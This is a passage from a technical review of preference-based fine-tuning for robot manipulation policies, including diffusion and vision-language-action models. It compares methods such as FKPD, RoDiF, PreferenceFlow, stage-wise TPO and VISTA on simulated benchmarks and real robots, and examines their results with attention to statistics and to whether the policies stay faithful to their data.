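Tang and colleagues tested the method on a Franka robot arm that had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger, with 50 trials per task. Mean success rose from 69% (138 of 200 trials) with the frozen policy to 90.5% (181 of 200) with the method. Fine-tuning the whole policy on the human corrections reached 84.5%. The gain over the frozen policy is far larger than chance would explain, but the lead over fine-tuning is only about 1.8 standard errors. With ten intervention episodes per task instead of fifty, the method reached 78.5%.

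Freezing the weights does not by itself keep the actions close to the data, so the method adds two terms to the preference model's training. One penalises gradients above a threshold, and the other pushes gradients towards zero near demonstrated actions. The table shows mean success without these terms.

| Training of the preference model | Same guidance weight | Weight reduced until the robot was stable |
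|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| No limit on large gradients | 15% | 81% |
| No zero-gradient term | 5% | 74.5% |
| Neither term | too unstable to test | 69% |

With neither term, the only stable setting performed no better than the frozen policy. The constraint therefore comes mainly from the size of the gradient. Removing the zero-gradient term also removes the demonstrations from the preference model's training, so that row shows the combined effect of removing both.

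The straight-line estimate could cause problems when the data have several modes. In the post example, early estimates lie close to the midline, where a finished action would cause a collision. The preference model then has to supply a gradient for an action that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons. Precise insertion is a poor test of this, because it probably offers few ways to succeed.

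The same paper includes a simpler alternative with a much firmer limit. The frozen policy generates five chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. This succeeded in 92% of trials, which was three more successes than guidance and not a meaningful difference. Picking the best of five samples can make no action more than five times as likely, however wrong the score is, and the reverse KL is at most 0.81. If the frozen policy hits the post once in a million decisions, the new rate is at most five in a million. The limit also applies to good actions. A route that the policy takes 5% of the time can rise to 23% at most, and a route it never takes still cannot be chosen.

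Both versions depend on the scores. When Tang and colleagues randomised the direction of the preference labels, the success rate with guidance fell to 63.5%, below the frozen policy's rate. They also note that the method has no guarantee for long tasks and needs a base policy that gets close enough for a local correction to help.

### What each method constrains

In the table, "coverage" means how much data support the policy needs before it can make an action common.

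| Method | Gap between winner and loser | Absolute likelihood | Coverage | Sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO's proximal regulariser | finite target | winners, losers and demonstrations | not directly | no |
| Cloning winners only | no limit | winners only | no | no |
| Less weight on the loser | no limit | partly, depending on $\lambda$ | no | no |
| χPO | limited by clipping | no | yes, if implicit rewards are bounded | no |
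| FDPP's reverse KL | not used | no | weakly | yes |
| PreferenceFlow, guidance | not limited | no | no | through the size of the gradient |
| PreferenceFlow, best of five | not limited | no | yes, at most five times the original rate | yes |

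## What do simulated benchmarks show about the trade-off?

In simulation, preference fine-tuning usually makes a policy do more of what the labels reward. The most direct test of the penalty varied its strength, β, for a robot that had to avoid obstacles. With a large β the policy kept its original behavior, and with a very small β it collided. Few experiments measure how far fine-tuned policies drift from their data, so there is much less evidence about that.

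### What the benchmarks test

Shan and colleagues tested FKPD on six of MetaWorld's simulated robot-arm tasks, using the recordings from Hejna and colleagues' work on Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL). The recordings consist of 2,500 episodes of 250 steps for each task. They come from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, not from human demonstrators, and the agent succeeded only about half the time.

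A script generates the preferences by cutting the episodes into segments of 64 steps and comparing them in pairs. A second trained agent estimates the regret of each segment. In each pair, the segment with less regret is labeled as preferred. The "dense" dataset pairs each of its 2,500 segments with every other, which gives about 3.1 million pairs. The "sparse" dataset has 20,000 segments but uses each only once, which gives 10,000 pairs.

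Labels based on regret suit CPL and FKPD better than they suit Preference-IQL (P-IQL), the two-stage method, whose reward model assumes that judges base their preferences on total reward.

Shan and colleagues mainly used the locomotion tasks from D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Scores are normalised returns, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. The "replay" datasets contain data an agent collected while it was still learning. A script again supplied dense comparisons.

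On both benchmarks, the success rate is the only measure of both alignment with preferences and fidelity to the data. It measures alignment because the labels favour segments that lead to success. It also falls if the policy's actions become unusable, so a drop is a rough sign that the policy has left the data. But it does not measure fidelity. A perfect copy of the MetaWorld recordings would fail about half the time, so any policy that does much better has changed the distribution. The success rate can't show whether that policy chooses good recorded actions more often or has found new ones.

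D3IL separates the two sides of the trade-off better, because people recorded its demonstrations and its tasks have several known solutions. Vatsa and colleagues adapted five of its tasks to test RoDiF. For each task they chose a preferred mode, collected runs in that mode (winners) and in other modes (losers), and paired every winner with every loser. On Avoid, their version of *Avoiding*, 20 winners and 20 losers give 400 pairs. They report the share of runs in the preferred mode and the share that complete the task.

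### FKPD against its competitors

Shan and colleagues compared FKPD with P-IQL, CPL and supervised fine-tuning, which first clones all the segments in the preference data and then only the preferred ones. The table gives MetaWorld success rates in percent, with results for dense pairs before the slash and for sparse pairs after it. The last row is a simple average over the tasks.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
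|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 66.9 / 67.0 | 70.6 / 75.0 | 80.0 / 83.2 | 77.0 / 76.3 |
| Button Press | 21.6 / 21.4 | 16.2 / 19.5 | 24.5 / 29.8 | 34.7 / 33.3 |
| Door Open | 63.3 / 63.6 | 69.0 / 79.0 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 87.7 / 84.3 |
| Drawer Open | 62.6 / 63.5 | 71.1 / 76.2 | 83.6 / 79.1 | 90.0 / 91.3 |
| Plate Slide | 41.6 / 41.9 | 49.6 / 55.5 | 61.1 / 56.4 | 58.3 / 66.3 |
| Sweep Into | 51.9 / 50.9 | 60.6 / 73.4 | 70.4 / 81.2 | 76.5 / 76.3 |
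| Average | 51.3 / 51.4 | 56.2 / 63.1 | 66.6 / 67.9 | 70.7 / 71.3 |

FKPD beats supervised fine-tuning and P-IQL on all six tasks with both datasets. It beats CPL on four of the six tasks with each dataset, by about four points on average. Each figure is a mean over three random seeds, and only three of the twelve differences between FKPD and CPL exceed two standard errors. Those three, Button Press with dense pairs and Drawer Open with both kinds of pairs, all favour FKPD. The results therefore support a modest advantage over CPL and a large one over supervised fine-tuning on the preferred examples.

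Sparse pairs provide eight times as many segments as dense pairs but only 1/300 as many comparisons. Switching from dense to sparse pairs improved P-IQL by seven points and FKPD by less than one. This may be because P-IQL's reward model needs examples from many different states, while FKPD clones the whole dataset before training on any comparisons.

The locomotion results are more mixed:

| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
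|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert | 82.9 | 109.8 | 107.9 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 48.3 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 80.5 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 68.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | 33.9 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 57.6 | 68.9 | 111.2 | 100.7 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 34.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.5 |

In Shan and colleagues' table, FKPD outperforms CPL on four of these six tasks, although they write that it does so on five. CPL leads by 10.5 points on Hopper with replay data and by 0.1, effectively a tie, on Walker2d with expert data. FKPD's win on HalfCheetah with replay data is also within the noise. FKPD beats P-IQL on three tasks and loses to it on the other three.

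On these tasks, but not on MetaWorld, Shan and colleagues also trained a critic on the comparisons and used it to filter out FKPD's poor candidate actions before the robot executed one. Choosing among samples can raise the score without changing the policy, as best-of-five selection did for PreferenceFlow. Shan and colleagues give no scores without the critic, so it is unclear how much of the locomotion result comes from the preference loss.

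The FKPD paper's appendix adds tests with a simulated hand that spins a pen and with a simulated kitchen. FKPD scored 56.0 and 63.5 on the two kitchen datasets, compared with 52.5 and 49.4 for CPL. On the pen it scored 53.1 and 56.5, well below CPL's 76.3 and 75.1. The competing methods' figures come from a 2023 paper in which An and colleagues proposed a different preference method, so these are not matched runs.

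### A better loss or a richer policy?

FKPD differs from CPL in at least two ways. It uses a diffusion policy instead of a Gaussian one, and it adds an anchor. Shan and colleagues credit the more expressive policy for the results on complex manipulation, but their penalty ablation and the table above together suggest that the policy class doesn't fully explain them.

The ablation's figures imply that the diffusion policy started with success rates of about 60% on Door Open, 62% on Drawer Open and 21% on Button Press. Supervised fine-tuning reached 64%, 64% and 21%, so the diffusion policy did not start with an advantage. Preference training without an anchor then lowered its success rates to about 35%, 16% and 0%. CPL, which applies a similar loss to a Gaussian policy, reached 78%, 79% and 30%.

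On these tasks, the more flexible policy did worse than the simpler one until it had an anchor. It may have more ways to widen the margin between preferred and rejected segments without acting any better. The comparison is rough because CPL can also give the rejected segment less weight, and the two methods use separately chosen hyperparameters. A Gaussian policy with FKPD's anchor would separate the effect of the policy's flexibility from that of the anchor, but Shan and colleagues did not train one.

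They also don't say whether their supervised baseline uses a diffusion policy. FKPD's nearly linear loss differs from cloning the winners mainly in its negative weight on losers, so if the baseline has the same architecture, its 20-point deficit shows that the negative weight helps. If the baseline is Gaussian, the deficit may come partly from the architecture.

These experiments don't test whether fine-tuning preserves several modes. The MetaWorld recordings for each task come from a single agent, which is unlikely to have learned many distinct ways of opening a drawer. The policies also received joint states instead of camera images and learned one task at a time, both of which Shan and colleagues name as limitations.

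### Steering a policy from one mode to another

RoDiF's experiments start from policies that already show several modes. On Avoid, for example, the cloned policy completed 78% of its runs, mostly by passing the obstacles on the right, and Vatsa and colleagues chose the left as the preferred side. The table shows the results with correct labels, in percent.

| Task | Preferred mode | Success before | Success after | Preferred mode before | Preferred mode after | Runs per evaluation |
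|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | pass on the left | 78.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Pushing | red block to red target | 57.7 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 68.2 | 100 |
| Sorting | red block, then blue | 82.0 | 83.9 | 22.8 | 38.2 | 50 |
| Aligning | push the box from inside | 5.0 | 12.0 | 81.7 | 90.0 | 20 |
| Stacking | red, blue, green | 23.0 | 28.8 | 26.1 | 51.7 | 20 |

The preferred mode became more common on every task, and on Avoid and Pushing the increase was far larger than chance would explain. The method also works with different architectures, since the five policies include two convolutional networks, two transformers and a plain feed-forward network.

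The last two rows are weak tests of the trade-off. On Aligning, a success rate of 5% means one success in 20 runs, and the policy already used the preferred mode most of the time. On Stacking, the success rate after fine-tuning varied by 12 points between repetitions, twice the improvement.

Fine-tuning slightly increased success rates on four tasks but lowered success on Pushing by 5 points, an exception to Vatsa and colleagues' statement that success rates rose slightly. If the spreads in the paper are standard errors, the drop is about twice its standard error and may be real. After fine-tuning, 68% of Pushing runs were in the preferred mode but only 53% succeeded, so some runs pushed the preferred way and still failed. If both figures are shares of all runs, at least 21% of runs succeeded in the preferred mode, compared with at most 20% before fine-tuning. That share therefore rose by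 between 1 and 53 points.

On Avoid, the preferred share and the success rate are identical after fine-tuning. Only completed runs probably count towards a mode on this task, since the preferred share never exceeds the success rate for any method. If so, every successful run after fine-tuning went left, whereas about 58% of runs had previously succeeded by going right. Fine-tuning therefore met the experiment's goal by removing a valid way of doing the task.

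Nothing in the loss preserves that mode, because every correct label favours the left. This suits a user who never wants the robot to pass on the right, but it leaves the robot without an alternative if something blocks the left. When the researchers reversed the preference and rewarded the side that the policy already favoured, the policy passed on that side in 84% of runs.

RoDiF also needs few recorded runs. On Pushing, ten winners and ten losers brought 76% of runs into the chosen mode, compared with 68% in the table, which used 30 of each. This doesn't show that fewer labels work better, because the chosen mode was different in the smaller test (the green block to the green target) and Vatsa and colleagues do not report a success rate for that test.

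### What happens when labels are wrong

RoDiF's robust loss treats each comparison as a vote on the policy. If $m_j$ is the policy's margin in favour of the labelled winner in comparison $j$, the vote is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m_j)$, which is close to 1 if the policy agrees with the label and close to 0 if it disagrees. For $N$ comparisons, leaving out a scale factor close to 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoDiF}}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\operatorname{sigmoid}(m_j)-(1-\gamma)N\right),$$

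where $\gamma$ is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. The policy needs to win only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the votes, so it can ignore the rest. In ordinary DPO, a label that the policy contradicts by a margin of 4 pulls with a weight of 0.98, twice that of an undecided pair. In the robust loss its weight is at most 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an undecided pair, so a wrong label loses influence once the correct ones have moved the policy against it. Vatsa and colleagues prove, for votes that are strictly 0 or 1, that the policy people really want stays among the solutions as long as $\gamma$ is not too small. The proof does not show that training will find it.

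To test the loss, they reversed a random share of the labels. These are the shares of runs in the preferred mode, in percent:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 20.3 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Pushing | 19.6 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| Sorting | 22.8 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Aligning | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Stacking | 26.1 | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 |

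With 30% of the preference labels wrong, RoDiF kept most of its improvement on Avoid and Pushing, and a little over half on Sorting and Stacking. Ordinary DPO on the same stored denoising chains did about as well as RoDiF when the labels were correct, but its performance fell faster as the share of wrong labels rose, and on Avoid its policy still sometimes produced the rejected mode of behavior.

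On Avoid and Pushing, the test was easier than real labelling because the researchers chose $\gamma$ using the true error rate (for example, 0.3 for 20% wrong labels), which nobody knows in practice. On the other three tasks they used 0.45 throughout, which is a fairer test, and the losses were larger on Sorting and Stacking.

The errors were also independent between pairs. Each winning run on Avoid appears in 20 pairs. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the run still wins about 14 of them, and the chance that it loses more than half is about 2%. A person who misjudges a run, perhaps because a near collision was hard to see, would probably misjudge it in all 20 pairs, so those errors wouldn't average out.

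### Comparison with three other preference losses

Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with losses developed for language models. SimPO drops the reference policy and requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin. CPO also drops the reference but adds a cloning loss on the winners. IPO keeps the reference and replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a target margin. Each table entry gives the success rate, then a slash and the share of runs in the preferred mode. The researchers do not name the task, but RoDiF's figures match those for Avoid, where the cloned policy succeeded in 78% of runs.

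| Loss | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| CPO | 76 / 69 | 77 / 70 | 78 / 71 |
| IPO | 65 / 63 | 49 / 47 | 69 / 58 |
| SimPO | 43 / 43 | 10 / 9 | 27 / 21 |

SimPO, which has neither a reference nor an anchor, nearly halved the success rate even with correct labels. CPO, which has an anchor but no reference, kept the success rate close to the original. This is consistent with Shan and colleagues' ablation, where preference training without any constraint ruined the policy and an explicit cloning loss prevented the damage. The comparison supports the view that the anchor protects the policy, but it doesn't isolate the anchor's effect because CPO and SimPO differ in other ways too.

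CPO raised the preferred mode from 20% to 69% of runs, and nine in ten of its successful runs went left. The researchers' conclusion that CPO fails to steer the policy, probably because of its cloning term, therefore seems too harsh. CPO also kept a few successful runs on the right, so it may have done better than RoDiF on fidelity.

The table is too noisy to rank the methods more finely. SimPO and IPO both did better with 30% wrong labels than with 20%, and CPO improved slightly with each increase, but more wrong labels should not improve results. Each result comes from 100 runs, so RoDiF's 9-point lead over CPO at 20% wrong labels is about 1.7 standard errors. The paper lists no hyperparameters for the three competing methods.

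The baselines' settings could matter a great deal. Rho and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO became unstable when they applied it in repeated rounds, because training could simply raise the denoising error on the rejected sample. They made it substantially more stable by starting each round from the previous round's policy, which also served as the new reference, by limiting the size of each gradient step, and by averaging the network's weights over time. A baseline that collapses in another paper's results may have been run without these precautions.

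*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* (2026) makes a broader comparison, testing several preference losses alongside plain diffusion policies. It also proposes its own loss, RKO, which draws on a method that learns from single runs marked good or bad instead of pairs. RKO matched users' preferences better with fewer demonstrations. According to the paper, preference methods also retain what the policy learned in pretraining. Retained skill is closer to fidelity than raw success is, but a policy can keep all its skills and still lose all but one way of performing each.

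### How β affects steering and collisions

The most useful evidence on the trade-off comes from a small experiment in which Vatsa and colleagues varied β on Avoid, with 20% of the labels reversed, and measured both success and use of the preferred mode. At β = 1, the policy stayed in its old mode. At very small values, the updates were so aggressive that the policy's trajectories were no longer smooth and the robot collided. A β of 0.1 gave the best balance.

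Both failures follow from how β scales the margin. With $\gamma=0.3$ and one label in five reversed, the votes reach their threshold at a margin of about 1.6, if all pairs have equal margins. To reach that margin, the log ratios of winner and loser have to differ by 1.6 at β = 1, by 16 at β = 0.1, and by 160 at β = 0.01. A difference of 1.6 makes the odds between them about five times as large. A difference of 160 is an enormous change in a diffusion policy, and the loss does not ensure that the policy achieves it by switching sides rather than by distorting its movements.

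The collisions are the closest thing in these experiments to a direct observation of a policy leaving its data. The researchers found the right β by letting the simulated robot crash at the wrong ones, which would be expensive with a physical robot. The value also doesn't transfer between tasks. They used 0.005 on Sorting, Aligning and Stacking, one twentieth of the value on Avoid, and report no sweep of β for those three tasks.

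Vatsa and colleagues also varied the two settings of the robust loss. Lowering the temperature of the votes from 1, as in the formula above, to 0.1 made each vote almost a yes or no. The gradient then nearly vanished and performance dropped. For $\gamma$, values equal to the true error rate or slightly above it worked best, and 0.8 was much too high. They say that at 0.8 the loss discards valid but imperfect trajectories. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Every vote is 0.5 before training, which already exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so training has almost nothing left to improve. However, in a separate test on Pushing with 80% wrong labels and $\gamma=0.85$, the policy did move towards the wrong mode, so their code may scale the votes differently from the printed formula.

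### When judges disagree without being wrong

RoDiF assumes that there is one true preference and that labels contradicting it are errors, but real judges may want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Diff-UAPA, a method that fine-tunes a diffusion policy on one group of users after another. Like CPL, it assumes that judgements follow regret, and it needs no reward model. It looks for the policy that is most probable given both the labels and a prior belief, expressed as a Beta distribution, rather than the policy that fits the labels most closely.

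A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, here the probability that one option wins. Suppose, for illustration, that four people compare passing the post on the left with passing it on the right, and all prefer the right. Fitting the labels alone gives a probability of 1 and a margin with no upper limit. With a moderate Beta(5, 5) prior, centred on one half, the most probable value is 0.67 and the margin is 0.69. If one of the four disagrees, the value falls to 0.58 and the margin to 0.34. If 40 people judge and all agree, the margin rises to 2.4. The policy therefore moves far only when there is a lot of consistent evidence.

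A prior of this kind also limits how hard training pushes winner and loser apart, which removes one cause of drift. It can't replace an anchor, because it doesn't constrain actions that nobody compared. Miao and colleagues report reliable alignment under varied preferences, in simulation and on real robots. Their results are evidence about how the method handles inconsistent users, but they don't show that the policy keeps what the minority wanted, because a policy that settled on the majority's route would look just as robust.

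### What the measures leave out

D3IL provides conditional behaviour entropy, a better measure of path diversity than those in RoDiF's tables. It can be scaled so that a policy that uses all 24 paths of *Avoiding* equally scores 1. If 12 of those paths pass on the left, a policy that uses those 12 equally scores 0.78, and one that always repeats a single left-hand path scores 0. If both policies always succeed, they have the same mode alignment and success rate. Vatsa and colleagues do not report the entropy, so it is unclear how many of the left-hand paths the fine-tuned policy still uses.

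Few papers measure how far the new policy moves from the data. Shan and colleagues' error curves come closest, but they cover only recorded segments. A direct check would take little effort and would not require moving the robot. One could sample action chunks from the new policy in recorded states, then compute how well the reference policy denoises them or how far each one is from the nearest recorded chunk in a similar state. Both measures would miss drift in states that are not in the recordings, where success rates remain the only evidence.

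The preference labels are another weak point. Those for MetaWorld and D4RL are based on estimated regret, and RoDiF's only record which mode a run belongs to. *DPDP* (2026), an offline reinforcement learning method that combines Diffusion-DPO with a cloning anchor, has no judge. It takes an action from a policy trained to maximise estimated value as the winner, and an action from a model of the recorded behaviour as the loser. If the value estimate for an unfamiliar action is too high, that action enters training as the winner. Luu and colleagues, who test their net-progress rule on the simulated Robomimic tasks, at least compare each run with an expert demonstration.

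Scripted labels are easy to produce and allow exact experiments, such as the one with reversed labels. But a script applies a single criterion consistently, and on MetaWorld and D4RL that criterion is doing the task well. Alignment and competence therefore rise together, and these benchmarks can hardly show a conflict between them. The conflict appears when people want something the task does not require, as in FDPP's Push-T experiment, where staying out of a corner lowered task success.

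## What has been found on real robots and with large models?

Two groups have fine-tuned VLAs on preferences from real robots and compared the results with cloning the same human corrections. Preference fine-tuning worked better in both comparisons, but its success depended heavily on a constraint. In the clearest experiment, a robot trained with plain DPO succeeded in 13% of runs, and adding a regulariser raised this to 88%. Neither group tested whether the models kept skills unrelated to the task they were trained on.

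### What changes with a pretrained model

Before fine-tuning, a VLA has learned from many tasks and often many robots. OpenVLA, a common choice, has seven billion parameters and outputs actions as tokens. π0-FAST also outputs actions as tokens, while π0 and π0.5 generate them by flow matching.

Preference data are scarcer here than in the simulated benchmarks. The studies below use 20 to 161 corrected runs or pairs per task, while the sparse MetaWorld dataset had 10,000 pairs. A large model can fit so few examples in many ways, some of which damage behaviour the examples don't show. Fine-tuning can also damage skills the model learned in pretraining that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the corrections.

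Camera images add another difficulty because a new tablecloth can change the input greatly without changing the right movement. A policy can also learn to rely too little on the image.

### From whole trajectories to stages

GRAPE (Zhang et al., 2024) applied DPO to VLAs using trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO), the loss on whole runs described earlier. GRAPE's only constraint is the reference policy in the log ratios.

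A single label for the whole run penalises good actions along with bad ones. Suppose a robot has 60 steps to put a cup on a plate. It reaches for, grasps and carries the cup well, but drops it in the last ten steps. TPO pushes down the log-probability of all 60 actions with equal weight, so five sixths of the push falls on good actions. Pushing up similar actions in the successful run only partly offsets this. TPO also treats a run that nearly succeeded the same as one that never touched the cup.

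In STARE-VLA, Xu and colleagues divide each run into stages, such as reach, grasp, transport and place. Simple rules mark the boundaries. For example, transport begins once the grasped object has risen above a small height. The loss compares the winner and the loser within a stage only if the robot completed the previous stage, so a run that fails at the grasp is not used to compare placing.

Each stage $j$ also has a cost $c_j$, such as the average distance between gripper and object during the reach. If $q_j$ is the average log ratio over the stage, $J$ the number of stages and $\lambda$ the weight of the cost, the loss is

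$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\beta\big[q_j^w-q_j^l+\lambda(c_j^l-c_j^w)\big]\Big)\right].$$

The costs contain no trainable parameters, so they can only change how much weight each stage gets in the gradient. The formula as printed changes it in the wrong direction. If the winner reached much more accurately than the loser, so that the cost term adds 2 to the margin, the stage's weight at the start of training is 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the winner reached much less accurately, the term subtracts 2 and the weight is 0.88. Training would give the most weight to stages where the label contradicts the cost. The stated aim is to concentrate on stages where the two runs differ most. That would require the opposite sign for stages the winner did better, so the code may differ from the formula.

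Xu and colleagues tested the loss only in simulation, on four tasks from SimplerEnv and four from ManiSkill3. They used 50 preference pairs for each ManiSkill3 task. The SimplerEnv pairs came from runs of Octo, an older robot model. The table gives mean success rates in percent over 300 episodes per task.

| Base model and benchmark | Cloning | GRAPE | Stage-wise TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
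| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

Comparing stages worked better than comparing whole runs in every row, with the largest gain for OpenVLA on SimplerEnv. About two thirds of that gain came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. This fits the argument about credit, because stacking depends on precise grasping and placement, which were the stages that improved most.

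The advantage over cloning is less certain. For π0.5 it is 3.4 and 2.1 points, or 1.7 and 1.2 standard errors. Xu and colleagues evaluated the preference-trained models every 1,000 steps and reported the best of 50 checkpoints. Even if all 50 were equally good, choosing the highest score would add about 3 points on SimplerEnv. The cloned baseline did not train on the successful runs in the preference pairs, so part of the gain could come from training on more successful runs. The comparison between the two preference losses is fairer because both used the same pairs and the same checkpoint selection.

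Reinforcement learning in the simulator achieved far more. After 600,000 steps of interaction with stage-based rewards, OpenVLA succeeded in 94.6% of SimplerEnv episodes without preference training, and in 98.0% with stage-wise TPO beforehand. Preference training therefore added 3.4 percentage points when the policy also had long training in the simulator, which is usually not possible on a physical robot.

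### Learning from interventions without matched pairs

A real robot can't simply return to an earlier moment and try again. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes matched pairs hard to collect, so their method doesn't use them. An operator watches the robot work and takes over when it gets into trouble. The ten actions before the takeover count as undesirable, and all other actions in the run, whether taken by the human or the robot, count as desirable.

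The loss builds on KTO, a method for language models that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Let $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log ratio of a recorded action, and $z_0$ an estimate of the reverse KL from the reference. Training maximises

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(\rho-z_0)&\text{for a desirable action,}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(z_0-\rho)&\text{for an undesirable one.}\end{cases}$$

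The term $z_0$ works more like a moving baseline than the penalty Xia and colleagues describe, because a larger $z_0$ raises the value of undesirable actions. A desirable action counts as improved only if its log ratio exceeds the policy's average drift.

The more important protection is that each log ratio enters on its own, so a fall in the probability of a desirable action lowers $v$ directly. As a result, $v$ distinguishes the earlier policies A and B, which have the same DPO loss although B mostly takes an unseen action. Three quarters of each training batch is desirable. With that mix, an exact KL and both weights set to 1, the average $v$ is 0.64 for A, 0.50 for the reference and 0.27 for B. In practice, $z_0$ is estimated from observations paired with actions recorded elsewhere, so the estimate would probably miss the unseen action. Even with $z_0=0$, the average for B is only 0.37.

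Xia and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ by decoding the policy's prediction into a movement and measuring its distance from the recorded one. They use this distance because a loss on token probabilities treats the token next to the correct one like any other wrong token, even though it produces almost the right movement. Desirable actions get more weight when the policy's prediction is far from them, and undesirable actions get more weight when it is close.

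They fine-tuned OpenVLA on four simulated RoboMimic tasks, using 50 runs with interventions per task. In the real-world task, the robot had to pick up a square piece and fit it onto a stick, with 100 demonstrations and 20 runs with interventions. They also tested the real task with the stick in new positions, a brown tablecloth instead of a white one, and a green stick instead of a black one. The table gives success rates in percent, with 20 trials for each real-robot entry.

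| Method | RoboMimic, mean | Real, unchanged | New position | New tablecloth | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned base policy | 40.5 | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| DAgger | 39.0 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| TPO | 41.5 | 75 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0 | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

DAgger serves as the control for extra data, using behavior cloning on the demonstrations and intervention runs combined. On the real robot, it succeeded in 22 of 80 trials, compared with 45 of 80 for the preference method, a difference of almost four standard errors. TPO had 36 successes, too close to 45 to rank the two preference methods. The evidence from simulation is weaker because, with 50 trials per task, the lead over DAgger is only about 1.8 standard errors.

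More corrected examples alone therefore don't explain the gain. But DAgger is a flawed control because, as described here, it also clones the robot's own actions in the intervention runs, including the mistakes that led to the takeover. Sirius, a cloning method that gives human interventions more weight, partly avoids this problem and still scored only 39.5% on RoboMimic, but Xia and colleagues don't report results for it on the real robot. A version of DAgger that left out the ten actions before each takeover would be a better control.

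The method also worked with π0-FAST, raising success from 68% to 76% on one simulated task and from 64% to 74% on another. TPO lowered success on the same tasks to 48% and 52%. But both base models output tokens, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge they have not tried the method on diffusion policies.

### Teaching a policy to use the camera

Preference training can also target how a policy uses its input. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much OpenVLA relies on the camera image. They added heavy noise to the image and computed the KL divergence between the token probabilities before and after. In 100 simulated runs, this divergence was higher in successful runs than in failed ones. For some tokens it was close to zero, meaning the image had almost no effect on the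 policy's choice.

VISTA creates preference pairs from the existing demonstrations, so it needs no preference judgments or new robot data. A tracking model follows points in the video, and the method draws the future paths of up to 16 moving points onto the current image. OpenVLA then predicts the actions that produce this motion. In each pair, the preferred action chunk is the recorded one, and the rejected chunk comes from another example in the same batch. Training uses the standard DPO loss at β = 0.1, with exact token likelihoods and no penalty beyond the reference policy.

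The drawn paths are not available when the robot acts, so a final stage clones the demonstrations again on ordinary images. An extra loss term keeps the network's internal representations similar to those of the frozen path-following model. Because the DPO-trained model is only a starting point and a teacher, this stage can correct some of the drift that DPO causes. None of the methods above ends with such a stage.

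VISTA raised OpenVLA's mean success rate on the four LIBERO suites, each with ten simulated tasks, from 76.3% to 79.4%. With 2,000 episodes per policy, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors. On CALVIN, a policy has to complete up to five instructions in a row in a simulated environment it did not see in training. VISTA barely improved OpenVLA on this benchmark, from 3.31 to 3.34 completed instructions on average. It improved OpenVLA-OFT, a version with continuous outputs, from 3.87 to 4.02.

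VISTA uses no extra demonstrations, so they can't explain its advantage. Longer training is also unlikely to explain the CALVIN result, because doubling the baseline's training left its score at 3.86. On LIBERO's spatial suite, Chen and colleagues also trained a policy by cloning on both ordinary images and images with drawn paths. It did worse than DPO followed by cloning, which did worse than VISTA. The comparisons don't include a teacher that learned to follow the paths by cloning instead of DPO, so one can't tell how much of VISTA's advantage comes from DPO's contrast and how much from transferring the teacher's representations.

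The losing chunks are also easy to recognise, because a chunk from another example often shows a different movement. Such pairs may teach the policy to connect images with movements, but they contain few of the near misses that matter in a precise insertion.

### How FlowPRO collects its pairs

FlowPRO obtains matched pairs by rewinding the robot. Wu and colleagues used a platform with two six-jointed arms and three cameras, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. When the operator sees a mistake coming, they trigger a rollback that returns the arms to a pose from before the mistake began. The part of the run from that earlier moment to the interruption becomes the loser. The headset shows the camera image from the earlier moment so that the operator can put the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the correct movement, which becomes the winner.

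Both trajectories start from nearly the same state, which DPO needs for its normalisers to cancel, but this means resetting the scene by hand. In a survey of the operators, about 56% of answers were positive on whether resetting the scene was quick and easy, the lowest share among the five questions.

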